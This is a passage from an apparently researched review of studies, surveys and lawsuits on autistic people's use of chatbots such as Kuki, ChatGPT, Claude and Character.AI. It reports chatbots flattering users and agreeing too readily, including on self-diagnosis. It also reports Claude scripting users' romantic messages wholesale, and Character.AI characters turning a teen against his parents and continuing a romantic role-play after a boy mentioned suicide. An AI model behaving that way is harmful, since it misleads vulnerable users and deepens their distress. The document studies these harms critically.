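No participant formed a relationship with Kuki. The autistic participants had expected more empathy and deeper conversation than the others, and Kuki's failures upset them more. One man told Kuki about his aunt's death and was disappointed by how little understanding it showed. When a young woman explained that a disability made some things hard for her to understand, Kuki suggested that more practice might help, which left her angry and upset. Two autistic participants gave up on the conversations.

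The published usage figures also suggest that the autistic participants were not unusually absorbed in Kuki. They spent about 27 hours on it in total, while the non-autistic participants spent about 54. One non-autistic woman accounted for 17 of the 54 hours, but the others in her group still averaged more time than the autistic participants did.

Xygkou and colleagues write in their abstract that the autistic participants trusted Kuki more, but on the trust questionnaire they trusted it less. The questionnaire difference was only just statistically significant, with six people in each group. The interviews suggest that people meant different things by trust. One autistic man said he could trust Kuki and found it a safe place to vent because it could not get angry with him. He apparently trusted it not to judge him, but he found its conversation very artificial and used it for only 24 minutes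 in three weeks.

Someone could briefly mistake even a crude chatbot for a person. When Kuki produced lines that seemed to describe sexual abuse, an autistic woman wondered whether to alert the authorities, then reminded herself that she was talking to a program. Her reaction fits the argument that people respond to the words first and correct themselves afterwards.

Participants formed no relationships with Kuki, but this is weak evidence about present-day companions. They blamed Kuki's poor memory and clumsy sympathy, which are much smaller obstacles in a chatbot that runs on an LLM. If those failings kept people at a distance, the same people might have grown closer to a newer product. Xygkou and colleagues also saw no sign that talking to Kuki improved anyone's social skills with people.

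### What online posts can show

Research on general assistants has found more practical uses. *Unlock Life with a Chat(GPT)* (2024), by Choi and colleagues, looks at how autistic people use LLM chatbots in daily life. According to Ma and colleagues, users in that study valued ChatGPT as a "non-judgmental space" for everyday chores.

Ma and colleagues gathered posts from Reddit, X and Tumblr that mentioned both ChatGPT and autism, written between January 2023 and September 2025. They used a language model to remove news stories and other irrelevant material, which left 3,984 posts. One researcher read these, excluded any about other people's experiences and gave short labels, or codes, to what the writers described, producing 239 codes for uses and 50 for risks.

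Benefits outnumber harms by almost five to one in these posts, but that ratio cannot be assumed to hold for autistic users in general. People post when something has delighted or alarmed them, and those who find a chatbot mildly useful may never mention it. Someone who is badly dependent may not recognise it, or may not want to tell strangers. The researchers could not confirm that the writers were autistic, or that they had written the posts without AI. Posts also leave out autistic people who do not write online, including many who need the most support.

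Posts can show better than questionnaires how a harm develops and what it means to the person. A questionnaire might record that someone uses ChatGPT for every email. In a post, that person can explain that it began with one difficult message and that their emails no longer feel like their own. They may still be wrong about the cause. Someone who blames ChatGPT for their loss of confidence might have lost it anyway after a bad year at work.

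### Translation and automated masking

The largest group of codes, 86 of the 239, concerned translation between autistic and non-autistic ways of communicating. One person wanted to tell a colleague that they had asked for help three times in a week while their own users were furious. ChatGPT made the demand polite for them, in a calm message saying that the system was working correctly at their end and that the colleague needed to take the lead.

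Another user had ChatGPT "humanize" their messages to sound less like an AI. Jang and colleagues reproduce an exchange in which the recipient of an email complained that its "AI design" lacked warmth and asked to deal with a human being. The sender replied that they were just autistic. Some autistic people may therefore use a chatbot partly to keep their writing from being mistaken for a chatbot's.

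The corresponding risk is what Ma and colleagues call automated masking. The user mentioned at the start, who could no longer send an email without ChatGPT, said they had come to rely on it more and more because the emails it rewrote got good results. Eventually it felt as if algorithms were talking to people through them, which the user called the "ultimate masking". Another user warned that the habit meant "shielding yourself from personal growth".

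Earlier research on masking does not settle how harmful this is. The email user described a loss of authenticity, which is part of the kind of masking that Hodge and Meltzoff linked most strongly to depression. But a chatbot also takes over much of the effort of masking. The effect might depend on who receives the message. Few people mind sounding unlike themselves in a request to the IT department, but someone who has ChatGPT rewrite every message to a friend may come to doubt that the friend likes them.

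Users also asked ChatGPT to interpret what others had written. They checked messages for sarcasm and hidden meanings, and one relied on it to detect gaslighting (manipulation that makes people doubt their own perceptions). This is risky because ChatGPT has only one side of the story. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026), a study of complaints on Reddit, describes a user who asked about a conflict with a colleague. ChatGPT told the user that their feelings were entirely justified and praised their bravery in raising the matter. The user later decided that they had been reading too much into the colleague's behaviour and that acting on the reply would have escalated an imaginary dispute. Nothing in the post indicates that this user was autistic, but an autistic user who already doubts their reading of colleagues may find it harder to reject such a reply.

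### Identity, diagnosis and agreement

Fifty codes concerned autistic identity. Some users had ChatGPT question them about the diagnostic criteria for autism, and one concluded "without a shadow of a doubt" that they were autistic. Another first learned from ChatGPT that they might be autistic and received a professional diagnosis a year later. Others recognised their own way of thinking in ChatGPT's literal, orderly answers. Some found this a relief after years of hearing that they were difficult.

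ChatGPT tends to agree with users, so such confirmation is unreliable. A user who suspects they are autistic will describe the experiences that fit, and the model may build on that description without asking about other explanations. One person joked that they had persuaded ChatGPT that it was "autism-adjacent" too. The user who later saw a professional had the best safeguard, because a clinician can ask about childhood and consider other conditions. The other user may have been right too, but ChatGPT's agreement added little evidence.

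Ma and colleagues classify this problem under "reinforcing delusional thinking", which accounts for 18 of the 50 risk codes and includes feeding obsessive medical research and confirming paranoia. The posts they quote support a milder claim. In most of them, autistic users warn others that ChatGPT agrees too easily and should not be used for diagnosis, and none of the writers describes having had a delusion.

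The paper also attributes the danger to autistic users being unable to tell emotional validation from confirmation of fact. It did not test this, and the people issuing the warnings were making that distinction themselves. Noshin and Sultana report an account of psychosis after months of ChatGPT use, but it came from a friend of the person affected. That person already had mental health problems and is not described in the post as autistic.

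### Help with starting and with calming down

Another 58 codes covered help with planning and starting tasks. Many autistic people know what they need to do but cannot start. Users typed in a jumble of thoughts or an overwhelming list, and ChatGPT turned it into an ordered list of tasks. One user wrote that ChatGPT made sense of "the rambles of my autistic brain".

Ma and colleagues warn that people could lose the ability to plan if a program always does it for them. This is their own inference, and it can't be tested using the posts. Someone who used to plan well might get worse without practice, but someone who has struggled for years to start tasks such as opening a letter has less ability to lose, and may do more once ChatGPT has supplied the first step. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know how each person managed before ChatGPT and how they manage on a day without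 it.

The remaining 45 codes concerned emotional support. One user typed that they were autistic and overwhelmed at a public pool, asked for help, and reported that "it HELPED". In such a crisis, how quickly a reply comes may matter more than how wise it is, and the user might have had nobody else to ask at the time.

Others turned to ChatGPT to avoid wearing out the people close to them. This could protect a friendship in which one person has been doing most of the listening, or it could leave a partner unaware that anything is wrong. A post gives only the writer's side, so researchers would also have to ask the friend or partner.

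Some users also found that ChatGPT's usefulness conflicted with their sense of justice. Sixteen risk codes concerned this conflict, including worries about the environment and the use of other people's work. One writer accepted that ChatGPT makes life easier for some autistic people but had given it up because of the harm they believed it does. This user was evidently able to stop, but lost a form of help by doing so, and that loss may be considerable for someone with few alternatives.

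### Users who share the critics' worries

Carik, Ping and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens*, studied Reddit discussions related to autism, ADHD, social anxiety and dyslexia. Users there worried about relying on chatbots too much and, like some clinicians and researchers, about losing human connection. Some also rewrote their prompts to get answers that suited neurodivergent people better. The study covers several conditions, so its findings do not describe autistic users alone.

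The same caution applies to *Navigating Neurodivergence with AI Chatbots*, a 2026 study based on 23 interviews of about 50 minutes. The researchers recruited through university mailing lists and Reddit, and participants had conditions including ADHD, autism, social anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder. The eight people mentioned earlier who used AI in place of human company show that this can happen among neurodivergent adults, but not how often it happens among autistic people. Interviews have one advantage over posts, because the interviewer can ask whom the person used to talk to.

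Users in Noshin and Sultana's study shared ways to reduce chatbot flattery. They told ChatGPT to challenge them, started new chats so that earlier messages would not influence the answer, or put the same question to another company's model. One reported that several weeks of adjusting the instructions had reduced the flattery to a tolerable level. These measures may work, but the evidence is users' own impressions. They also depend on users suspecting that the chatbot is flattering them, and Noshin and Sultana point out that the people most at risk may be the least likely to suspect it.

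### When an update takes the support away

Noshin and Sultana studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, dated July to December 2025. They found this material by searching for words related to sycophancy, so it leans towards complaints. Based on a word count, about 1.4% of the discussion was classed as being about addiction, but this doesn't show what proportion of users are addicted. Many of the most alarming stories also come from friends and relatives, whereas Ma and colleagues kept only first-person accounts.

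Two of the first-person accounts come from people who called themselves neurodivergent but did not say they were autistic. One, whom Noshin and Sultana describe as having ADHD, used ChatGPT to collect scattered thoughts and explain them to others. This user admitted to "a kind of dependency" but defended it because it was a comfort to stop masking for a while. The researchers reworded all the posts to protect the writers, so the phrase may not be the user's own. The user did not describe what happened when ChatGPT was unavailable, so it is unclear whether this was dependence or only frequent use.

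The second user had relied on ChatGPT while recovering from a painful childhood, and called it "mom". It had offered praise when the user was being harsh on themselves, and they felt they were beginning to rebuild their life. Then a version update changed how it replied, and the encouragement stopped. Their distress at the loss fits the definition of dependence, but it does not show that the earlier support was worthless, since people are also distressed when they lose a good therapist. But a therapist who leaves would normally give notice and help the client find someone else.

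Noshin and Sultana do not name the update the user wrote about. It may have been OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, during the period they studied. OpenAI restored the model for paying users within days, after complaints. The autistic businesswoman in Hollis's account suffered a similar loss when an update altered her Replika companion.

The two users would probably have needed different things from the company. If an update made ChatGPT worse at helping the first user sort their thoughts, they could look for another program that did it well. The second user missed a particular way of speaking and the history that went with it, so a more capable model would not have helped.

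## Surveys and long-term studies of attachment, loneliness and dependence

The user who called ChatGPT "mom" was clearly attached to it, but one account cannot show whether autistic people become attached more often than others, or whether attachment leaves them worse off. Surveys can compare hundreds of people, and long-term studies can show which change came first by questioning the same people repeatedly. Very few of either have measured autism, and the largest recruited from the general population, so they offer only indirect evidence about autistic users.

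### Autistic traits and attachment to ChatGPT

*Theory of Mind and Social Anxiety in Emotional Attachment to AI Chatbots* (Suriano, Fabio and Plebe, 2025) surveyed 286 Italians aged 18 to 35 who used ChatGPT at least once a week. The researchers recruited participants through WhatsApp contacts and social media, and more than two-thirds of them were students. The researchers used a questionnaire to measure autistic traits, which vary across the whole population, and did not require participants to have an autism diagnosis.

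Participants completed four measures online:

- The Autism Spectrum Quotient has 50 statements, such as "I tend to notice details that others do not", and gives a point for each answer typical of autism.
- In the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, people look at 36 photographs of eyes and choose which of four emotions each one shows. This was the study's measure of theory of mind.
- A six-item questionnaire asked about anxiety in social situations.
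- A 12-item questionnaire asked how far people agreed, from 1 to 7, with statements such as "I feel affection for ChatGPT". It originally measured attachment to brands.

People with more autistic traits were slightly more attached to ChatGPT. The correlation was 0.18, so autistic traits accounted for about 3% of the variation in attachment. Someone who scored six points above average for autistic traits would typically score about two points above average for attachment, where scores ranged from 9 to 70. Most people were not very attached. The average attachment score was 21.7, or about 1.8 per statement, where 1 means "strongly disagree".

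Suriano and colleagues then tested an explanation with a mediation model, in which one variable affects another by way of a third. They expected people with more autistic traits to be worse at recognising emotions and more socially anxious, and expected both of these to make ChatGPT more attractive. The model gave these estimates, where 0 means no relation:

| Link in the model | Estimate |
|---|---|
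| Autistic traits to score on the eyes test | −0.29 |
| Autistic traits to social anxiety | 0.53 |
| Score on the eyes test to attachment | −0.18 |
| Social anxiety to attachment | 0.04 (not significant) |

Multiplying the two estimates along a route gives its strength. The route through emotion recognition has a strength of −0.29 × −0.18, or about 0.05, roughly 30% of the total link of 0.18. Theory of mind therefore explains only part of the link in this model. The route through social anxiety has a strength of about 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero.

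The second result counts against the argument that chatbots attract people by relieving anxiety. Participants with more autistic traits were considerably more anxious around others, yet anxious participants were no more attached to ChatGPT than calm ones. But the questionnaire measured affection for ChatGPT, not what people used it for, so someone who used it to avoid every telephone call but felt no affection for it would score low.

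The theory-of-mind result is also less certain than it looks. The researchers set a significance threshold of p < 0.003 to allow for the number of tests they ran. The link between the eyes test and attachment had a p-value of 0.004, and the whole route through emotion recognition had one of 0.006, so both miss the threshold if it applies to the model. Some of the published scores are also impossible on the scales described. The lowest reported attachment score is 9, but twelve statements rated at least 1 must add up to at least 12. The highest reported anxiety score is 30, but six items rated from 0 to 4 can add up to no more than 24. These may be errors in describing the scales, but they leave it unclear how the researchers scored them.

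Suriano and colleagues surveyed young Italian ChatGPT users and found a weak tendency for those with more autistic traits to be more attached to ChatGPT. They describe this as a finding about "individuals with autistic traits", which suggests a separate group, but everyone in the survey had some autistic traits. The average score was 20.7 out of 50, and clinicians commonly use a cut-off of 29. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 25 to 30 participants reached the cut-off, and even a score above it is not a diagnosis. The tendency may or may not be stronger among autistic people.

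### Why mediation in a single survey cannot establish cause

The participants answered everything at about the same time, so the data can't show the sequence of events that "mediation" implies. The data contained only correlations, and the researchers chose the direction of each arrow in the model based on theory. A model with some arrows reversed might fit the data just as well. For example, someone who spends every evening with ChatGPT may get less practice at reading faces, in which case attachment would lead to poor emotion recognition.

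A third factor could also cause both the poor test scores and the fondness for ChatGPT. For example, a student who has slept badly for months might do poorly on 36 photographs of eyes and also find ChatGPT comforting at night. Loneliness is an obvious candidate because it is more common among autistic people and could make anyone fonder of a chatbot, but Suriano and colleagues did not measure it.

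Reverse causation can be ruled out in some cases, since using ChatGPT doesn't make anyone autistic, but answers to a questionnaire about autistic traits can change. For example, a person who has withdrawn from others after a bad year may stop agreeing with the questionnaire's statement "I enjoy chatting in company". Researchers could get closer to the cause by measuring emotion recognition first and attachment several months later. An even better test would be to teach emotion recognition to half of a group and see whether that half became less attached.

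The same problem affects other surveys of chatbot use. Smith and colleagues cite a survey of 404 people in which long sessions were associated with problematic use, which was in turn associated with loneliness. Long sessions may lead to problematic use, which then makes people lonely, but it is equally possible that lonely people talk for longer and find it harder to stop. The survey did not select participants by whether they were autistic.

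### Do autistic people see minds in machines?

Attachment may also come from anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute thoughts and feelings to things that are not human. *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies* gives the example of seeing a doll locked in a box as lonely. If autistic people anthropomorphize more than others, they might also be more inclined to believe that a chatbot cares about them.

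Theories differ on whether autistic people should anthropomorphise robots and dolls more or less than other people do. Autistic people often do worse on tests of inferring what others think and feel, so they should anthropomorphise less if both draw on the same ability. But *People with Autism Spectrum Disorder Could Interact More Easily with a Robot*, a review, also describes research that treats these as separate abilities and allows that autistic people may anthropomorphise more.

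Several findings favour the second view. *Imagining Others' Minds* discusses a study by White and Remington in which 56% of autistic participants said they personified objects. White and Remington suggest that difficulty in understanding minds may lead people to do this, but they did not test their participants' understanding of emotion, so this explanation is a guess. *Anthropomorphic tendencies in autism* describes an experiment in which people had to spot a social blunder. Those with more autistic traits did worse when the characters were human, but autistic traits made no significant difference when the characters were not human.

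In *Seeing More Than Human*, Atherton and Cross (2018) review similar evidence and conclude that autistic people may have less difficulty with theory of mind when the characters are cartoons or animals. They also report that autistic people show greater interest in such characters. This complicates the Italian result, because skill at reading human eyes may be a poor predictor of how someone responds to a character with no eyes.

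People can personify an object, for example by feeling sorry for an old chair they throw away, without being deceived by it or relying on it. The closest finding to over-reliance comes from *Robot-Assisted Autism Therapy (RAAT)*, which reports that autistic children were more likely than other children to think a robot could grow up and feel pain. Those who saw the robot as more human were also less likely to learn to distrust it.

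That is a reason to be careful with products for autistic children. It is much weaker evidence about autistic adults typing to a general assistant, which has no body but writes far better than such a robot talks. The experiment suggested earlier, which mixes good and bad advice, could test this in adults if it also recorded which participants attribute feelings to the chatbot.

### Children with special educational needs

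*New report reveals how risky and unchecked AI chatbots* describes a survey of 1,000 children and 2,000 parents in the United Kingdom by the online-safety organisation Internet Matters. Of the children, 64% used chatbots, and 35% of those users said using one was like talking to a friend.

According to The Decoder's *Vulnerable kids are nearly three times more likely to use companion AI*, 71% of the children the survey classed as vulnerable used chatbots, compared with 62% of their peers. The vulnerable children were also nearly three times as likely to use companions such as Character.AI or Replika. When asked why they used chatbots, 23% of them said they had nobody else to talk to, and 16% said they were looking for a friend.

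These figures cover a broader group than autistic children. Internet Matters' *Me, myself & AI* (2025) counts a child as vulnerable if the child receives support for special educational needs, has a formal plan for such support, or has a physical or mental health condition that requires professional help. This could include autistic children, but also children with dyslexia or severe asthma. The difference might come mainly from one kind of child within the group, but the published comparison doesn't show which.

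The 23% figure may be the most useful, because it suggests that the chatbot filled a gap for many of these children, though an adult may have been able to fill it instead. Internet Matters' *Me, Myself and AI* also reports that almost a quarter of child users had asked chatbots for advice, which ranged from what to wear to practising conversations they wanted to have with friends.

### A month of assigned conversations

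The general-population studies are larger and better designed. Only one is a large randomised experiment, and it found less than either side of the debate might have hoped. In that experiment, which Smith and colleagues mention briefly, researchers randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT for 28 days. They did not select participants for autism.

The experiment varied whether participants typed, spoke to a neutral voice or spoke to an engaging one, and whether their conversations were open-ended, on personal subjects or on impersonal ones. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot, or about 11 per person per day. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

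Neither the voice nor the subject had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes after a month, although the chatbot and the users behaved differently in different conditions. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. Those who trusted it more, or found it more socially attractive, also scored higher for dependence and problematic use.

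Only the first of these results has the strength of a randomised experiment. The trial randomly assigned participants to the engaging voice, so the groups should have been alike in other ways. It did not randomise how long people used the chatbot, and the heavy users may have been having a worse month, with more free evenings and more to talk about. The link between heavy use and worse outcomes is therefore the same kind of evidence as an ordinary survey provides, although it comes from a trial.

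The null result does not show that chatbots are harmless either. Everyone in the experiment used a chatbot, so it could not compare using one with not using one. The smaller 21-day trial described earlier did have a group without a chatbot, and found no overall effect. A month may also be too short for friendships to lapse. To test whether heavy use causes harm, researchers would have to randomly assign the amount of use, for example by capping it for half the participants.

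### Which comes first, loneliness or the chatbot?

A survey can find a link between chatbot use and loneliness because lonely people turn to chatbots, which is known as reverse causation. Suppose a student's only close friend moves away in September, and in October he starts talking to a chatbot most evenings. A questionnaire in November records him as both a heavy user and lonely. His answers add to the link, even though his loneliness came first and the chatbot may have eased it.

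Enough students like him would produce the result that *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* reports among Danish high school students. Those who had friend-like conversations with chatbots were lonelier, and felt less supported by others, than those who did not use chatbots. A third factor can also produce this result. An autistic adult who loses a job also loses daily contact with colleagues and gains 40 free hours a week, so loneliness and chatbot use may rise together without either causing the other.

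Researchers can partly resolve this by questioning the same people several times. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, the 12-month study mentioned earlier, did so with more than 2,000 adults from four Western countries, again without selecting for autism. The results depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their use of social chatbots later became lonelier. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, greater use did not significantly predict any loss of connection, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more.

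The researchers tentatively interpret these results as a circle in which lonely people turn to chatbots and then feel more isolated. The broader measure may have been too slow to register a change within a year. Or the single question may have picked up passing moods, in which case the apparent harm could be slight or even due to chance. The researchers call their analysis exploratory and urge caution, which is warranted because the two measures disagree.

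Even knowing which change came first would not show that one caused the other. Someone whose marriage is failing might start confiding in a chatbot in March and report feeling isolated only in June, after a separation that the chatbot did not cause.

Other long-term research has not filled the gap. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a meta-analysis of 21 papers that also found links in both directions between use and loneliness. Pi and Hunter (2026), in *A Structured Survey of Longitudinal Studies on Social AI Companions*, examined 17 studies of companion chatbots. Most were labelled longitudinal, but none defined the term. Few tracked how people changed during the study, and the others only compared the beginning with the end. Pi and Hunter list whether companions support or replace human relationships among the questions that remain largely unexplored.

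### Companionship on Character.AI

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. The survey did not select participants based on autism. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026.

Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using the service, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with a character. Asking users only for their main reason may therefore miss much of the companionship. Some of these relationships were probably role play, though, and those users may not have been looking for companionship.

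People who used the service more intensively reported higher well-being, but those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being. The coefficient for companionship use was −0.48, or about half a standard deviation if the study scaled this figure like its others. This link was stronger among those who used the service intensively or disclosed a lot about themselves.

Hours and habits are a poor measure of harm, because people who scored highly on the intensity scale were, on the whole, doing better than other users. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, the supplement to the journal version, lists the scale's seven items. They include daily time, how far the characters have become part of a routine, and how sorry the person would be to lose them. The average answer to the last item was 5 out of 7.

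Zhang and colleagues found that users with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to give companionship as their main purpose for using chatbots. A decrease of one standard deviation in network size raised the probability by about three percentage points. Users with smaller networks also tended to have lower well-being, and this link was not detectably different among those who used chatbots for companionship. If chatbot companionship made up for a shortage of friends, the link should have been weaker in that group.

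Because the survey took place at one point in time, reverse causation could explain all of these links. People who feel low may seek comfort from a character and tell it more about their troubles. The study also included 4,664 chat sessions donated by 237 participants, but these donors had lower well-being and disclosed more to chatbots than participants who declined. According to the supplement's text, they also used the service more intensively, but its table shows the opposite.

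### What 1.5 million conversations show

Surveys depend on what people notice and are willing to admit. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues instead used software to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's general assistant, without reading users' raw messages. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic. The team had no information about which users were autistic.

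The researchers looked for conversations that could lead a user to believe something false, adopt a value judgement that was not really their own, or act against their own values. They call this disempowerment. The most common severe risk was that a user would come to believe something false, and it appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, subjects on which many autistic users seek advice.

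In some conversations, Claude scripted users' romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, giving them text ready to send, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait. The users appeared to send the messages with little or no change and came straight back for the next one. Sharma and colleagues say these users were not developing the ability to communicate on their own. Some people who had sent messages drafted by Claude regretted it, with comments like "it wasn't me". The autistic user whose emails had come to feel like algorithms talking made a similar complaint.

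The study's measure of disempowerment does not depend on hours of use. Losing a skill or deferring to someone else's judgement does not count as disempowerment in itself. Sharma and colleagues compare losing a skill to forgetting how to navigate by the stars once one has satellite navigation. By this standard, an autistic worker who has Claude reword 20 routine emails a day may be no worse off, provided the emails say what the worker means. But a single message that ends a friendship on Claude's advice could be disempowering if the user did not really want to end it.

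Dependence is harder to see in this material because a single transcript seldom shows how the user managed on a day when the service was down. Privacy rules limited the researchers to single transcripts, so they mostly measured the potential for harm. The rate of one in 1,000 is also per conversation, so it does not give the proportion of users affected. One person may have had many of the worst conversations.

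Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favorably than average. Among conversations on which users submitted feedback, the share with this level of potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and the people who submit feedback may have changed over that time.

### Attachment, addiction or frequent use?

Reported rates of chatbot addiction vary so widely that the studies cannot all be measuring the same thing. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* reports addictive patterns in 32.7% of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe. It also reports a study of Chinese adolescents in which 17% were dependent on AI at first and 24% a semester later. About a quarter of the adolescents dropped out in between, so if light users were more likely to leave, the rate would have risen without anyone becoming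 more dependent. In another survey, of 1,000 users of LLM chatbots, 76% showed light to moderate dependence. None of these studies selected participants for autism.

The 2026 review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* notes that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots. Many studies adapt criteria for gaming or internet addiction, such as needing more and more of the activity or feeling bad without it. Five of the eight studies of emotional dependence in the review used an addiction framework. Questions written for gambling or gaming may give misleading results when the activity is also useful. An autistic person who relies on ChatGPT to get started each morning would probably feel bad without it, even if they weren't addicted.

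The scoping review of mental health harms adds that dependence scales may not distinguish emotional from functional dependence. The person who called ChatGPT "mom" and the person who could not send an email without it might get the same score but would need different help.

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a sound concept. Another critical review, *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, graded 22 empirical records on dependence by how well they could support a conclusion, placing 16 in the lower category and six in the moderate one.

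Psychologists who study children and parents, or couples, use a stricter definition of attachment than the Italian survey did. They look for signs such as seeking closeness, distress at separation and turning to the other for safety in times of trouble. A questionnaire about affection for ChatGPT does not test for distress at separation. According to the HBS AI Institute, the Harvard researcher Julian De Freitas argues that AI companions can meet these criteria. Smith and colleagues cite a survey of 123 Replika users that supports his view, in which those who rated the relationship more highly also reported more signs of withdrawal. The participants were not selected for being autistic, and they were recruited from companion-chatbot groups, whose members are probably more attached to their chatbots than most users.

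The critics have the better case on addiction, since a high score on a borrowed questionnaire does not establish loss of control or damage to someone's life. Some people may still be harmed. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that people who use chatbots the same amount can be using them for casual enjoyment, for occasional reassurance or as a central way of coping with distress. *How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation* recommends distinguishing these uses by measuring how people react when the chatbot is temporarily unavailable, whether it adds to or replaces human support, and whether they try to calm themselves without it.

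### Applying the results to autistic people

Even if the large studies had asked about diagnosis, they would have included too few autistic people to show whether chatbots affect them differently. The WHO estimates that one person in 127 is autistic. At that rate, a sample of 981 would include about eight autistic people, the Character.AI sample about nine and the 12-month study about 16. Autistic people may be more common among chatbot users, but even three times as many would be too few.

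To test whether the link between chatbot use and later loneliness differs for autistic people, a study could recruit several hundred autistic and several hundred non-autistic people and follow them over time. It would have to report results separately for people with an autism diagnosis and people who identify as autistic without one, in case they differ. If the link were similar in autistic and non-autistic people, researchers would have good reason to apply findings from the general population to autistic users.

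The questionnaires would also have to mean the same thing to autistic and non-autistic people. *Experiences of friendship among autistic adults* combines four studies in which 782 autistic adults scored 61.8 on average on a friendship questionnaire and 924 non-autistic adults scored 76.7. Part of that gap may reflect fewer or weaker friendships, and part may arise because the questionnaire gives higher scores for a style of friendship that many autistic people do not want. Questions about being alone have a similar weakness because they may confuse loneliness with chosen solitude, which Muris and colleagues treat as distinct. A question about distress when the chatbot is unavailable may measure a dislike of sudden changes in routine that is not specific to chatbots.

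People's reasons for using chatbots also affect how well these findings apply to autistic users. Many participants in the Character.AI study used it for entertainment, while the autistic workers in Jang and colleagues' study wanted help with their jobs, and five of them had nobody else to ask. A finding about people who use a chatbot instead of seeing friends has little bearing on people who would not have been seeing friends anyway. It applies more readily to an autistic user who has friends and has started to cancel on them.

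## Individual cases: court filings and published accounts

Lawsuits and press interviews describe a handful of autistic users in far more detail than any survey, and some quote the conversations. Three American lawsuits, two against Character.AI and one against OpenAI, concern users whose autism is on record. Most of the detail comes from complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. A complaint gives one side's version, written by its lawyers to win the case, before a court has tested it.

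### A teenager in Texas

In December 2024, the parents of a 17-year-old known in court as J.F. sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google. Their *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas’ Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024) describes a kind boy with "high functioning autism" who had thrived on homeschooling. He downloaded Character.AI in about April 2023, aged 15, without his parents' knowledge. They had set his phone to block apps rated above 12+, but Character.AI was rated 12+ in Apple's store until July 2024.

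According to the complaint, J.F. then almost stopped talking, lost 20 pounds and had panic attacks when he tried to leave the house. He began to harm himself, and he attacked his mother when she took his phone. A psychologist and other therapists could not find out what was wrong. His mother discovered the app in November 2023, when she saw a message urging a younger sibling to download it.

The screenshots are the strongest evidence. When J.F. planned to show his parents his injuries so that they could help, one character replied that his parents didn't "sound like the type of people to care". Another message described killing one's parents as an understandable response to limits on screen time. But one character asked him to promise not to hurt himself again and advised him to call a hotline. His parents captured only a fraction of the conversations, so outsiders cannot tell how typical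 the worst ones were.

If the screenshots are genuine, they show what the program wrote to a minor, but not that it caused J.F.'s decline. His parents noticed the changes before they knew about the app and had to work out the order of events afterwards. They also cut his screen time in response to his aggression, which made him more aggressive. J.F. may have turned to the characters because he was already distressed, and they may still have made him worse. He told his parents he would go back to Character.AI at the first chance, which suggests dependence, although losing his phone also meant losing his other apps.

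J.F.'s mother told a US Senate hearing in September 2025 that he was living in a residential treatment centre (transcript in Lima-Strong, 2025). She testified that Character.AI had forced the dispute into private arbitration, arguing that he had accepted its terms at 15 and that those terms capped the company's liability at $100. Character.AI declined to discuss the lawsuit with ABC News (2025), which named and interviewed both parents. A Google spokesman told reporters that user safety was "a top concern" (Michigan Public, 2024).

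### Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024, about ten months after he started using Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times (abridged in ISPR's *Can AI, and our robot stories, be blamed for a teen’s suicide?*, 2024) that Setzer had a childhood diagnosis of mild Asperger's syndrome, which clinicians now count as autism. Garcia told Roose that he had never had serious behavioural or mental health problems before.

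Setzer became attached to his favourite character, based on a figure from *Game of Thrones*, although he knew it was not a person and a notice above every chat stated that the characters' words were made up. He gave up basketball, lost interest in playing games with friends and spent hours alone in his room.

Setzer's parents arranged therapy, and after five sessions he had a diagnosis of anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist did not know about Character.AI and blamed social media. Setzer preferred to confide in the chatbot. When he mentioned thoughts of suicide, its reply discouraged him, but it was written as if from a lover who could not bear to lose him. Garcia testified that the chatbot never told him it was an AI or that he should get help from a person.

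In their last exchange, Setzer wrote of "coming home" to the character, and it urged him to do so. Garcia regards this as encouragement to die. The reply could also have been an ordinary continuation of the love story, but that would not excuse the design, because the program carried on with the role-play after Setzer had told the character about suicidal thoughts.

In May 2025, a judge allowed part of the lawsuit to proceed. The defendants had argued that constitutional protection for free speech barred Garcia's claims and that the app was not a product under liability law. In its *Order* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida assumed her allegations were true, as the rules require at that stage, so the order does not confirm them. Its summary of Setzer's life does not mention Asperger's. Character.AI denied her allegations in a statement quoted in the BBC's *'A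 predator in your home'*. By then the company had announced that it would stop under-18s from talking directly to its characters.

### Settlement, bankruptcy and the missing conversations

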